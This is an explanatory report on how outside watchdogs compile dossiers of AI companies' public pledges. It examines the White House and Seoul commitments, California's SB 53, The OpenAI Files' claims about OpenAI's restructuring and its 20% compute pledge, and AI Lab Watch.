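# Watchdog dossiers of AI companies' past pledges

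## What a dossier of past pledges is and what it has to show

A dossier of past pledges is a published collection that pairs an AI company's public promises with what the company later did, and gives sources for both. A pledge can be any public statement by a company about what it will or will not do, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release or keeping a nonprofit in charge of the company. Since 2024, a few small nonprofits, academics and individuals have compiled such dossiers. They cover the companies that build the most capable AI systems, especially OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and rivals such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

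Outsiders compile these dossiers because nobody else is responsible for checking most pledges. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out that voluntary measures carry no penalties and often come with no monitoring. They found that the White House took pledges from sixteen companies without setting up any way to check on them. The record is also hard to assemble. Companies put their pledges in blog posts, testimony to legislators and policy documents. Wang and colleagues, who went through hundreds of company documents, complain that firms take down pages or leave important ones several layers down in a website.

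A company can also change the text. In March 2025 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, reported that Anthropic had deleted its pledges to the White House from its website. People of Color in Tech covered the report in *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). Other changes are made openly. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), outside reviewers concluded in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development near specified danger thresholds. The reviewers were grading companies for the Future of Life Institute, which has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk, so the panel is not neutral. But anyone who wants to dispute its conclusion needs the earlier wording.

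### Archive, tracker and scorecard

An archive collects documents about a company and lets readers go through them. The main example is The OpenAI Files, which two nonprofits, The Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, released on 18 June 2025. The Tech Oversight Project's *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025) puts the number of sources in the hundreds. Fortune (2025) described a lengthy report that raises questions about some of OpenAI's leaders and the company's attitude to safety. Readers of an archive can check the documents themselves, but they can't see what the compilers left out.

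A tracker's compilers update its entries as companies meet, miss or rewrite their pledges. The examples in this report are the Midas Project's Seoul Tracker, which follows pledges companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and its Watchtower, a log of changes to companies' policies. Trackers need upkeep because an entry marked "not yet published" becomes false on the day the company publishes.

A scorecard turns judgments about companies into grades or percentages, and its makers need a rubric, or written rules for awarding points, to do this consistently. AI Lab Watch, a website that grades AI companies on safety, publishes a scorecard. It also has a page of pledges, but its *AI companies' commitments* states that this page has no connection to the scorecard. A grade therefore doesn't show whether a company kept its word, since a company can earn points for a safeguard it never promised or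 lose points for lacking one.

The forms overlap in practice. The Seoul Tracker records what companies have published and also gives grades. METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous abilities in AI models, only lists the safety documents that companies have published and the signatories that have published none. METR notes in *Frontier AI Safety Policies* that listing a document is not an endorsement.

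### The texts that recur

Most entries in these dossiers go back to one of a few texts. The oldest that covers several companies is the set of eight White House commitments. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made them in July 2023, eight more companies followed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. In the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the companies promise to:

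1. have insiders and outside experts attack their models to find flaws ("red-teaming");
2. share information about risks with each other and with governments;
3. protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model;
4. reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities;
5. help users recognise AI-generated sound and images;
6. publish reports on what their models can and cannot do;
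7. give priority to research on societal risks;
8. build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges.

An outsider can check whether a report exists, but it is much less clear what would count as failing to prioritise research. The companies said they intended the pledges to last until regulation covering substantially the same issues came into force, but the text does not define which regulation would qualify.

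The Seoul commitments, formally the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, date from 21 May 2024. Sixteen companies agreed to them at first, including firms from China and the United Arab Emirates, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). The central pledge was that each company would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), also commits companies to set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable and, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep risks below them. Companies could change their approach later if they publicly explained the change and the reasons for it.

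A safety framework is a company's own document on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The first appeared in September 2023, before any government had asked for one at the Seoul summit, and twelve companies had published theirs by the time of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve frameworks and found the wording so vague that outsiders have trouble predicting what a company will decide or telling afterwards whether it kept its pledges. A company that adopted every leading practice then in use among its peers would have scored 54%, three times the median.

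California now requires part of this by law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025). Its main duties apply to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a company must publish a safety framework and comply with it. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, although the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, and only the state's Attorney General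 can sue for it.

So a compiler who finds that a company ignored its own framework may now be describing a breach of law. But the company still writes the framework, and the legal duty to follow it doesn't cover pledges the company makes elsewhere, such as in a blog post or an interview.

### What an entry has to establish

Every entry that accuses a company of breaking a pledge has to establish what the company said and when, what the pledge required, what the company then did, and whether that conduct conflicts with the requirement. Quoting the company correctly is usually easy, but an accurate quotation can make a wrong verdict much more credible.

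In May 2024 Norvane, an invented company, writes on its blog, "We will publish a system card with every major new model." (A system card is the report a company publishes with a model, describing its tests and safeguards.) In September 2025 Norvane releases a model called Mini without one. A compiler copies the sentence, adds the date and a link, confirms that Mini has no system card, and files the pledge as broken. The quotation, date and link are correct, and the card is missing. But further down the same post, Norvane had defined a major new model as one more capable than anything it had released before. Mini is a cheaper, weaker version of a model that got its system card in June. The compiler misread the pledge, which didn't require a system card for Mini.

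The White House commitments present this kind of problem. Where they mention particular models, they cover only those above a certain level of capability, and Wang and colleagues note that this level changed. In July 2023 the commitments covered models more powerful than the industry's current frontier. By September the White House had changed this to models more powerful than the signing company's own best. If a company's new model beats its previous one but trails a rival's, the company owes the public a report on it only under the September wording. The compiler of an entry about one of the first seven signatories needs to say which wording they applied.

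Sometimes the dispute is over whether a document counts towards a pledge, and a tracker with only the categories "met" and "missed" would have to choose one. The Seoul text calls for a framework "focused on severe risks". By late 2025, IBM had summarised its existing AI governance practices and Samsung had published a safety framework for on-device AI. METR listed neither company among those that had published a policy or among those that had published nothing, and described each document in a separate note.

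How much a lack of public evidence shows about a company's conduct depends on the kind of pledge. If a company promised to publish something and a careful search doesn't find it, that is strong evidence that the company broke its pledge. A lack of public evidence shows very little about a promise to guard model weights against theft, since a company may have good security and good reasons not to describe it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own study, noting that, apart from the pledge on public reporting, the companies had never promised to disclose how they were meeting the White House commitments.

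A dossier also has to show that the company's conduct conflicted with its pledge. When Anthropic's White House pledges vanished from its site, co-founder Jack Clark said the company still intended to honour them, People of Color in Tech reported. The deletion is worth recording, but deleting a pledge isn't the same as breaking it. In February 2026, Futurism reported, Anthropic revised its safety framework and dropped a 2023 pledge to stop training a model if it could not guarantee adequate safeguards. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, argued that unilateral pledges made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. If Anthropic never trained a model in breach of the old rule while it was in force, it would be wrong to call the pledge broken. It would also be odd to call it kept, because a pledge to stop matters most when stopping would hurt the company. An accurate entry would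 record that the company withdrew the pledge, with the date and both versions.

### Why dated copies matter

All of this depends on having each pledge as it was worded at the time. METR's *Published company policies* contains nine versions of Anthropic's framework, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4 in 2026. Anthropic published version 3.0 in February 2026 and had replaced it three times by the end of May. A compiler who judges the company's conduct in March 2026 by the version on its website today is using the wrong text.

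Even a small difference in a pledge's wording can matter, as OpenAI's founding announcement shows. In the post on its website, dated 11 December 2015, OpenAI (2015) now says that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". Ariel Conn (2015) reproduced the announcement for the Future of Life Institute on the same day in *OpenAI Announced*, where the phrase is "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". The condition about safety is missing from the page that most readers would now consult. The two copies don't show why. OpenAI may have edited its post, or it may have sent out a press release with slightly different wording. A web archive's capture of OpenAI's page from December 2015 would show which happened, and careful compilers save a capture as soon as they cite a page so that they have this evidence.

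Official filings are better still, because a company can't quietly revise last year's. American charities describe their mission every year in a public tax form, and the programmer Simon Willison used OpenAI's forms to trace its wording year by year from 2016, when it wrote that it wanted to "openly share our plans and capabilities". The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* recounts that OpenAI's 2022 form described building AI that "safely benefits humanity", and that the word "safely" was gone by the 2024 form. The filings prove that the language changed, but a mission statement is a broad aim, and dropping a word from it does not show that OpenAI did anything less safely.

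Some publishers make the compiler's job easier by recording when a text was changed or copied. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) has a public update log, which shows that officials added signatories on 7 February 2025. AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies, labels its copy of the Seoul text with the collection date, 22 September 2024, and warns that the original may have changed since.

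### OpenAI's changes of legal form

Many of the pledges in these dossiers concern who controls OpenAI and who gets its profits. The company's legal form changed as follows:

- **11 December 2015.** OpenAI starts as a nonprofit. Its founders write that it will build value for everyone rather than for shareholders.
- **11 March 2019.** OpenAI (2019) announces a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control. Investors in the first round can earn at most 100 times their money, later investors negotiate their own caps, and everything above the caps belongs to the nonprofit.
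- **5 May 2025.** After months of pursuing a conversion into a for-profit business, as Fortune (2025) reported, the company reverses course. Under the revised plan from OpenAI (2025), the nonprofit keeps control, the for-profit arm is to become a public benefit corporation (a company that must weigh its mission as well as its shareholders' interests), and ordinary stock replaces the capped returns.
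- **28 October 2025.** OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, announces that the restructuring is complete. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI Group PBC.

OpenAI's *Our structure* puts Microsoft's stake at roughly 27% and the Foundation's at 26%, with a right to more shares if the price rises far enough. The Foundation appoints the Group's whole board and can replace directors at any time.

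OpenAI has said since 2019 that its nonprofit governs the business, but its account of how profit is shared has changed. The nonprofit once had a claim to all profit above the caps, and it now owns a share like other stockholders, plus the right to additional stock. In May 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive, defended the change by arguing that caps suited a world with one dominant developer of advanced AI, and that there were now many. Whether OpenAI broke a pledge by removing the caps depends partly on the 2019 announcement, in which the company wrote of its new structure that "we may update our implementation as the world changes", while declaring itself committed, "legally and personally", to the mission.

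## The OpenAI Files

*The OpenAI Files* (2025) lists the removal of the profit caps as its first finding. The Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project published this archive on 18 June 2025, six weeks after OpenAI announced it would remove the caps and four months before the restructuring ended them. According to The Verge's *The ‘OpenAI Files’ will help you understand how Sam Altman’s company works* (2025), Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's executive director, had been collecting public information about the company for about a year and spent the last month turning it into a report. The report is an interactive website with charts and more than 10,000 words, or over 50 pages. The Tech Oversight Project counted more than 200 sources.

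The findings fall into four areas. Dmitriy Filonov, a journalist who summarised them for Oninvest in an article also called *The OpenAI Files*, lists these among the main ones:

- Restructuring: OpenAI plans to lift the limit on investors' returns, its nonprofit may lose power over the business, and investors pushed for both changes.
- CEO integrity: senior colleagues tried to remove Sam Altman at each of the three organisations he has run. He denied knowing about harsh exit agreements although he had signed documents that provided for them, and he repeatedly lied to OpenAI's directors.
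- Transparency and safety: OpenAI threatened departing employees with the loss of their shares if they criticised it, and it hurried safety tests to meet release dates.
- Conflicts of interest: directors have money in companies that do business with OpenAI, Altman played down his own financial interest, and OpenAI announced no recusals from the decision on the restructuring.

"The OpenAI Files" also proposes reforms to OpenAI's governance, its leadership and how it shares the benefits of AI. It calls for the company to keep the profit caps, put its mission first and accept oversight that would hold it to past pledges. It also calls for a new investigation of Altman. Filonov asked who would force OpenAI to do any of this, since the two nonprofits can only monitor the company. The attorneys general of Delaware and California had power over the restructuring, and OpenAI was already negotiating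 with them.

### Public sources that some readers took for leaks

*The OpenAI Files* draws on public material. The Verge mentions corporate disclosures, legal complaints, open letters and press reports as sources. Nolan (2025), in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*, adds social media posts and notes that news outlets had already published much of the information. The foot of the project's home page describes its subject as "publicly documented concerns".

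Some coverage instead suggested that the documents were internal or leaked. The Decoder's *New platform calls for more transparency in OpenAI's AI development* described a site that "compiles internal documents", and the newsletter AI Exec's *The truth behind OpenAI* carried the line "Leaked docs reveal everything". The mistake was easy to make, because *The OpenAI Files* states that the Midas Project has collected "hundreds of OpenAI documents, employee testimonies, and media reports", which could suggest a leak and interviews. Filonov seems to have read it that way, because he wrote that insiders had described a reckless culture "to analysts". The home page's source for that claim is a New York Times article from June 2024.

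The OpenAI Files are a compilation of existing evidence rather than a leak, and their 200 sources are not all independent. For example, The Atlantic reported that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, said Altman should not have "the finger on the button for AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most human work). The compilers took the quote from The Atlantic, and Nolan repeated it in an article about the Files, so all three publications are citing a single remark.

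What a reader can check depends on the kind of evidence behind an entry:

| Kind of evidence | Example in the Files | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own publications | The 2019 announcement of the capped-profit company | The full text, on OpenAI's website |
| A document that a journalist saw | The exit agreement that Vox described in May 2024 | Vox's account of the terms |
| A statement that an insider published | Jan Leike's post saying safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | The post itself |
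| A remark that a journalist reported | Mira Murati's doubts about Altman | That The Atlantic printed it |
| The compilers' own estimate | Altman's investment portfolio | Individual holdings that are public, but not whether the list is complete |

The layout of the home page hides some of these differences. Leike, Murati and Sutskever have matching entries, each with a job title, a time of departure, a quotation and a date. Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's research on controlling very advanced AI, wrote his sentence himself when he resigned in May 2024. Murati's and Sutskever's remarks became public through Karen Hao's reporting in The Atlantic, and The OpenAI Files gives both the date of her article, 15 May 2025. According to Nolan, Murati made her remark to staff in 2023, while she was still chief technology officer. Readers who see that she left in late 2024 and that the quotation is dated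 May 2025 will probably assume she said it after leaving.

The insiders also had their own interests. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that Murati took part in decisions to refuse computing power to the safety team that Leike co-led. Leike left for Anthropic, a competitor. To keep their shares, departing employees had to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, so some critics are probably missing from the record. Several of those who talked to journalists did so anonymously.

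The entry on OpenAI's exit agreements is one of the better supported ones. Vox's reporter had seen the text. Altman then wrote on X that he had been unaware of the clause about taking back shares and was "genuinely embarrassed", and that OpenAI had never used it. The OpenAI Files counters this denial with documents he signed that gave the company that power. His signature shows that he approved the documents, but not whether he had read that clause. The dispute is about what he knew, so the reader doesn't have to interpret a pledge.

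### The "Then" and "Now" quotations

*The OpenAI Files* presents OpenAI's change of direction on its home page as two dated quotations. "Then" comes from the announcement of 11 March 2019, in which OpenAI wrote that it had designed its capped-profit company to put the mission "ahead of generating returns for investors" and was committed to it "legally and personally". "Now" comes from a post of 27 December 2024, *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission*, in which OpenAI (2024) planned to turn the business into a public benefit corporation, which must "balance shareholder interests, stakeholder interests, and a public benefit interest".

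Both quotations are genuine and correctly dated, so they pass the first test of an entry. But each has an ellipsis that leaves out important words.

The OpenAI Files omits two sentences from the 2019 announcement. One would have strengthened its case: "The mission comes first even with respect to OpenAI LP's structure." The other includes OpenAI's reservation that it might update its implementation as the world changed, which is probably the most relevant clause in the announcement for a reader who wants to know whether OpenAI was free to change its structure. From the 2024 text, the Files cuts the words "and the OpenAI mission as its public benefit interest". Without them, the "public benefit interest" could be almost anything, and the reader doesn't learn that the mission would be one of the things the new corporation had to weigh.

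The 2019 statement ranked the mission above investors' returns. A stronger passage a little further down said that all investors and employees signed agreements that the company's duty to its Charter, a statement of its principles, came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". A duty that always comes first is different from an interest that directors balance against others, and the difference remains when the missing words are restored. The OpenAI Files could have made its point without the cuts by using the stronger passage as its "Then" quotation.

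OpenAI's December post described only a plan, and the company had changed it by the time the Files appeared. Under that plan, the public benefit corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the nonprofit would hire staff for charitable work in areas such as health care and education. On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. The sentence under "Now" was still accurate in June, because OpenAI still meant to create a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares, but the post it came from was out of date on who would run the company.

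The OpenAI Files mentions the change elsewhere on its home page, where it says that OpenAI "claims to have reversed course" and that the details suggest the nonprofit's board would still lose some of the authority it needs. But a reader who sees only the pair gets a superseded document labelled "Now". The May announcement would have been the better choice, and it supports the site's argument at least as well, since in it Altman wrote of "moving to a normal capital structure where everyone has stock".

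Whether the conduct conflicts with the pledge depends on how one reads the word "balance". OpenAI went from ranking the mission first to describing a form of company that weighs it among other interests. This comparison doesn't show that OpenAI had put investors ahead of the mission in any particular decision.

### The profit cap

According to the home page, OpenAI once capped investors' profits "at a maximum of 100x" so that the proceeds from AI capable of automating all human labour would go to humanity. "Maximum" is correct, because in 2019 OpenAI expected the multiple to fall after the first round of investors. A later passage refers more loosely to "100x caps on how much money investors could make". "Humanity" is shorthand for OpenAI's nonprofit, which would have decided how to use the money.

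OpenAI had already changed the caps between its 2019 announcement and its 2025 one. Republic World (2025) gives the sequence as 100x, then 20x, then "single digits", followed by a rule change, made public in 2023, that loosened the limit by letting the caps rise 20% a year from 2025. Republic World got this list by asking OpenAI's ChatGPT to explain the Files, so it would be poor evidence by itself. But *Four predictions about OpenAI’s plans to retain nonprofit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that The Economist had reported the annual increase in 2023. A cap that grows by 20% a year doubles in just under four years and is ten times as high in under thirteen.

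It is harder to say that removing the caps broke a pledge. In 2019 OpenAI wrote that it was "hopeful" the structure would last until its mission was complete, but it kept the right to revise the structure and did not commit to keeping the caps until any particular date. It expected, but did not promise, lower multiples for later rounds. The complaint in "The OpenAI Files" still has force, because a profit cap costs investors nothing until profits become enormous, and OpenAI removed its caps before they could cost investors anything.

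What the nonprofit gave up depends on how much money OpenAI eventually makes. Suppose that the caps of all investors and employees added up to $1 trillion, an invented figure. If OpenAI returned $1 trillion in total, the nonprofit would get nothing under the old rule, whereas a 26% shareholding would bring it $260 billion. If OpenAI returned $2 trillion, the old rule would give the nonprofit $1 trillion and the shareholding $520 billion. The two arrangements are equal when total returns reach about 1.35 times the sum of the caps:

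V − C = 0.26V, so V = C / 0.74 ≈ 1.35C

Here V is everything OpenAI returns and C is the sum of the caps. The calculation leaves out future share issues, which would shrink the 26%. It also leaves out the nonprofit's right to extra stock, whose value is listed as unspecified in the *November update* from Not For Private Gain, a group that campaigned against the restructuring. On these assumptions, the nonprofit is better off with shares if OpenAI does moderately well and worse off if it does spectacularly well. The caps were meant for spectacular success, and the finding in the Files also concerns that case, since it refers to AI that automates all human labour.

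OpenAI could have raised the caps instead of abolishing them. *Four predictions* argues that a cap of 10,000x would not have been unreasonable. People who expect AI to create practically unlimited wealth should accept a cap that high, since investors would still get only a small part of the total. But investors wanted no cap. According to the Fletcher School, the $6.6 billion OpenAI raised in late 2024 would turn into debt unless the company converted to a more traditional business without caps.

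The OpenAI Files also says that OpenAI "has admitted" it was restructuring to "appease investors". "Appease" is the compilers' word, but the finding is right in substance. OpenAI wrote in its December 2024 post that investors wanted to back it but "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness".

### The 20% of computing power

The press release for the Files accuses OpenAI of "multiple failures to live up to past safety commitments". The best-known case is a pledge from 5 July 2023. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company announced a team led by Sutskever and Leike that would look for ways to control AI much smarter than people. It also promised the problem "20% of the compute we've secured to date", spread over four years. ("Compute" means computing power, mostly in the form of specialised chips.)

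OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, to be used over four years on the problem of controlling superintelligent AI. People often repeat this as a promise to give its new team a fifth of OpenAI's computing power. But the pledged amount doesn't grow as the company buys more chips, and it wasn't reserved for that team. OpenAI called the team its "chief basic research bet" but wrote that it expected "many teams to contribute".

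The evidence that OpenAI fell short comes mainly from Kahn's Fortune article of 21 May 2024, published days after Sutskever and Leike left and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people. Half a dozen anonymous sources who knew the team's work told him that it never got close to 20%. Researchers could ask for extra capacity between OpenAI's quarterly reviews of its computing budgets, but the sources said that managers routinely turned down the team's requests. Leike had written publicly that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute", and five of the sources backed his account. The sources disagreed about when the trouble started. Most said it got worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, while one said the team had been short from the beginning.

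One of Kahn's sources also said that OpenAI had never set out how to calculate the 20%. The team didn't know whether it would get 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first and most of the total in the fourth year.

Whether OpenAI was on schedule depends largely on which of these readings is used. The company owed the team 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023, to be provided by July 2027. If it spread this evenly, it should have provided between 4% and 5% by the time of Kahn's article. If it left most of it to the last year, 1% or 2% would have been enough. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that the team had received only about 1% to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware. Assuming that this figure is a share of the same total, OpenAI was far behind on an even schedule and roughly on time on the most generous one.

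It is hard to believe the generous reading that OpenAI planned a large increase in the fourth year, since it would then have had little reason to break up the main team in the first year or refuse it spare capacity. But Kahn's sources knew about one team, and the pledge also covered work by others. OpenAI could have given Kahn a total for all its teams, but it did not respond to him.

An accurate entry written in May 2024 would have said that half a dozen anonymous insiders described OpenAI as well short of the pledge, that OpenAI had not defined the target, and that it had until July 2027 to meet it. Kahn's statement that "OpenAI never fulfilled its commitment" fairly described what the disbanded team had received, but it was premature as a verdict on the pledge, which had three years left to run.

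### Estimates of ownership and conflicts of interest

The OpenAI Files include some of the compilers' own estimates. The Verge describes both the chart of OpenAI's corporate structure and the list of Altman's investments as the nonprofits' "best guess". The list includes Retro Biosciences, Helion Energy, Reddit, Stripe, Rewind AI and Rain AI. The compilers looked for companies that had some business with OpenAI, such as a partnership, a supply contract or takeover talks.

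According to Filonov's summary, The OpenAI Files put Altman's fortune at $1.6 billion and found that much of it consisted of investments in OpenAI's partners. Showing this requires both his total wealth and the value of those holdings. Estimating these figures is reasonable because private investors rarely publish what they own, but estimates make a firm conclusion difficult to support. The total alone was uncertain. Oninvest added that Forbes had it at $1.8 billion two days after the Files appeared.

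In 2019, OpenAI pledged that only a minority of its board could hold financial stakes in the capped-profit company, and that only directors without such stakes could vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. The rule covered only stakes in OpenAI itself, so a director who owned part of one of its suppliers could gain from the company's growth and still comply. The OpenAI Files objects that OpenAI counts such directors as independent. That is a good argument that the rule was too narrow, but it doesn't show that anyone broke it.

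The OpenAI Files states that OpenAI announced no recusals from the decision on the restructuring. Directors can recuse themselves without a public announcement, so this doesn't show that none did. The lack of an announcement would be much stronger evidence if OpenAI had promised to publish recusals.

### Johnston's "archival project"

Johnston described the Files to The Verge as an "archival project" that would show what OpenAI was like then and what it is like now. He said the compilers were "asking the reader to draw their own conclusions". Parts of the site fit that description. The compilers quote OpenAI's own texts and link to sources, so readers who distrust a summary can often check it.

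The OpenAI Files also states its own conclusions at length. It calls the restructuring "the final unmasking of a company that can no longer sustain its founding myth". It says that OpenAI's promises "have repeatedly crumbled under the weight of market forces", and that the insiders' stories "paint a picture of an organization in crisis". Much of this commentary comes before the quotations meant to support it.

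The press release went further, quoting Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, as saying that Altman "has repeatedly lied to board members". She also accused him of self-dealing and of refusing to spend money on making products safe. The charge of repeated lying is also among the site's findings, and Filonov gives two of the examples. Altman is said to have falsely told directors that OpenAI's lawyers had approved an exception to a safety process, and to have falsely claimed that one director wanted another removed.

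If both accounts are right, Altman made two false statements. To call them lies, the compilers would also have to show that he knew they were false. This is easier in the second example, since people don't usually invent a colleague's opinion by accident. But both examples concern private conversations, so readers have to rely on what the participants later told others. An outside investigation looked into the allegations behind Altman's removal in 2023 but produced no written report, according to Tech Brew. The compilers ask for a new investigation, which could supply the record that their strongest accusation lacks.

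The OpenAI Files also makes the disputed claim that Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman once ran, forced him out. After a later press account of his departure, Y Combinator's co-founder Paul Graham denied that the account was accurate. In *OpenAI #16*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that Graham had misdescribed the account and had not contradicted it. Mowshowitz may well be right, but an archive that leaves the judgement to its readers would print Graham's denial next to the allegation.

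In the press release, Johnston said that OpenAI's nonprofit form created "a legal obligation to every reader of this report", and that the restructuring might deprive each of them of something they were entitled to. The nonprofit did have a duty to pursue its public mission. But in American law a state's attorney general normally enforces a charity's duties, and an ordinary reader of the Files could not have sued for a share.

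The OpenAI Files are still useful, because a one-sided collection can contain authentic documents. But readers should treat the Files as a case against OpenAI, with the quotations as evidence, and should look up the full text of any quotation that has an ellipsis.

### Nine months without an update

A copy of the home page stored in March 2026 was marked "Last Updated June 18, 2025". The OpenAI Files still said that OpenAI "plans to remove limits on investor returns" and was "attempting to remove those profit caps", although the restructuring had removed them in October 2025. The pair of quotations still had the December 2024 plan under "Now", and the home page had no list of corrections.

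This fault matters less in an archive than it would in a tracker, because the old documents haven't changed. But the compilers wrote their findings in the present tense, and a visitor in 2026 had no sign that some of them described a finished event. Not For Private Gain handled the same history better. Its *November update* has a table with separate columns for OpenAI's earlier structure, the December 2024 proposal and the completed restructuring, which makes it clear which changes were proposed and which were made.

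The group has also returned to the question behind one of the Files' main findings, whether the nonprofit would keep enough authority to hold the company to its mission. In its *Sept 2026 update* (2026), Not For Private Gain sees early signs that the nonprofit is not overseeing the company as closely as intended in the restructuring agreements, and that it may lack the staff and access to do so. These signs support the compilers' prediction, but they are reported by the compilers' allies, who concede that much of the relevant information is not public. The agreements require OpenAI to publish a yearly report on its progress towards the mission, but as of September 2026 it had not published the first.

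### How journalists used the Files

The press mostly treated the Files as a guide to stories it already knew. The Verge described the site as a single place to find what it and others had covered piece by piece, and focused on who stood to gain from OpenAI's success. Nolan's report for Fortune was mainly about Altman and the colleagues who had turned against him. Rebecca Bellan of TechCrunch focused more on the proposed reforms and the power held by a few AI companies. NASCUS, an association of American credit union regulators, reposted her article (*The ‘OpenAI Files’ Push for Oversight in the Race to AGI*), so the Files reached people well outside the technology press.

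Claims changed as they passed from one outlet to the next. Bellan wrote that senior employees had tried to oust Altman in 2023 over "deceptive and chaotic behavior". In the Files, that complaint comes from senior employees at his first start-up, many years earlier. Bellan kept the compilers' caution about Altman's investments, writing that the listed companies "might be" in his portfolio. The Blaze's *Why each new controversy around Sam Altman’s OpenAI is crazier* was less cautious. After listing its own charges against Altman, it says the Files catalogue "many other serious transgressions", as if everything in them had been proved.

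Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist, made more limited use of the site. He cited it on directors' conflicts of interest in Obsolete's *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era*, published the day the two attorneys general approved the restructuring with conditions. The Files are probably best for this kind of use, because a reporter who needs background on one point can find the source and check it.

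OpenAI declined to comment to The Verge and did not answer Fortune. Its silence doesn't confirm any of the specific charges, but the company has records that could settle several of them, such as those about computing power and recusals. Later in 2025, it sent subpoenas to some of its critics.

There is little sign that officials or courts relied on the Files. The case closest to their subject was Elon Musk's lawsuit, which accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of "stealing the charity". A federal jury found for OpenAI and Altman in May 2026, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026). The compilers say they had no support from Musk, and the jury ruled on his claims, so the verdict doesn't show whether any particular entry in the Files is accurate.

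### The open letter of August 2025

Seven weeks after the launch, the Midas Project tried to get from OpenAI some of the information it could not find in public sources. It organised an open letter with Not For Private Gain's lead authors and EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of Californian nonprofits, philanthropic groups and unions. Encode AI (2025) announced the letter on 4 August with more than 100 signatories, among them the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, the law professor Lawrence Lessig and the actor Stephen Fry. Several had worked at OpenAI or sat on its board, including Jacob Hilton, a former researcher, and Helen Toner, a member of the board that dismissed Altman. According to The Midas Project, the letter eventually gathered more than 10,000 signatures.

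The signatories put seven questions to OpenAI about the restructuring. According to Futurism's *Demand and Deliver*, one was whether the company would keep its "legal duty to prioritize" its mission of benefiting humanity over profits. The question raises the same point that the "Then" and "Now" quotations were meant to illustrate, but it doesn't depend on which words the compilers chose to quote. OpenAI completed the restructuring twelve weeks later. In 2019 it had written that the mission came first, and it now describes the new company as "required to advance its stated mission and consider the broader interests of all stakeholders".

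## AI Lab Watch

AI Lab Watch, a website that Zach Stein-Perlman launched on 30 April 2024 and maintained for almost a year and a half, covered several companies, whereas the OpenAI Files cover only one. *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) described the project as "unincorporated, unfunded" and his alone. He had first hoped to attract public attention, but weeks before the launch he realised that this wouldn't happen, and he published mostly to learn from readers whether he should continue. He thought a version for the public would need a credible organisation behind it, recognised experts to do the scoring, and less emphasis on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster). The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index later came closer to that description.

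The site's three main parts were a scorecard, a resources section and a blog. In the scorecard, Stein-Perlman listed actions he thought companies should take and gave points based on public information about what they were doing. The resources section held reference pages, including a list of the companies' pledges. Only this list resembles a dossier, and it was not used in the scoring. He announced the list on AI Lab Watch on 31 May 2024 and called it the best page in the resources section.

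The separation between pledges and scores is easy to miss because some of the first scorecard's criteria were themselves about promises. For example, a company could earn points by promising to assess risks before releasing a model.

### How he read a pledge

Stein-Perlman paid close attention to wording and sources. On 21 May 2024, the day the UK government announced the Seoul commitments, he reproduced their clauses in *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*. The index of his posts gives the date and shows that the post linked to the government's page. His copy is four months older than the one in AGORA, so it is useful for finding out what the companies agreed to on the first day.

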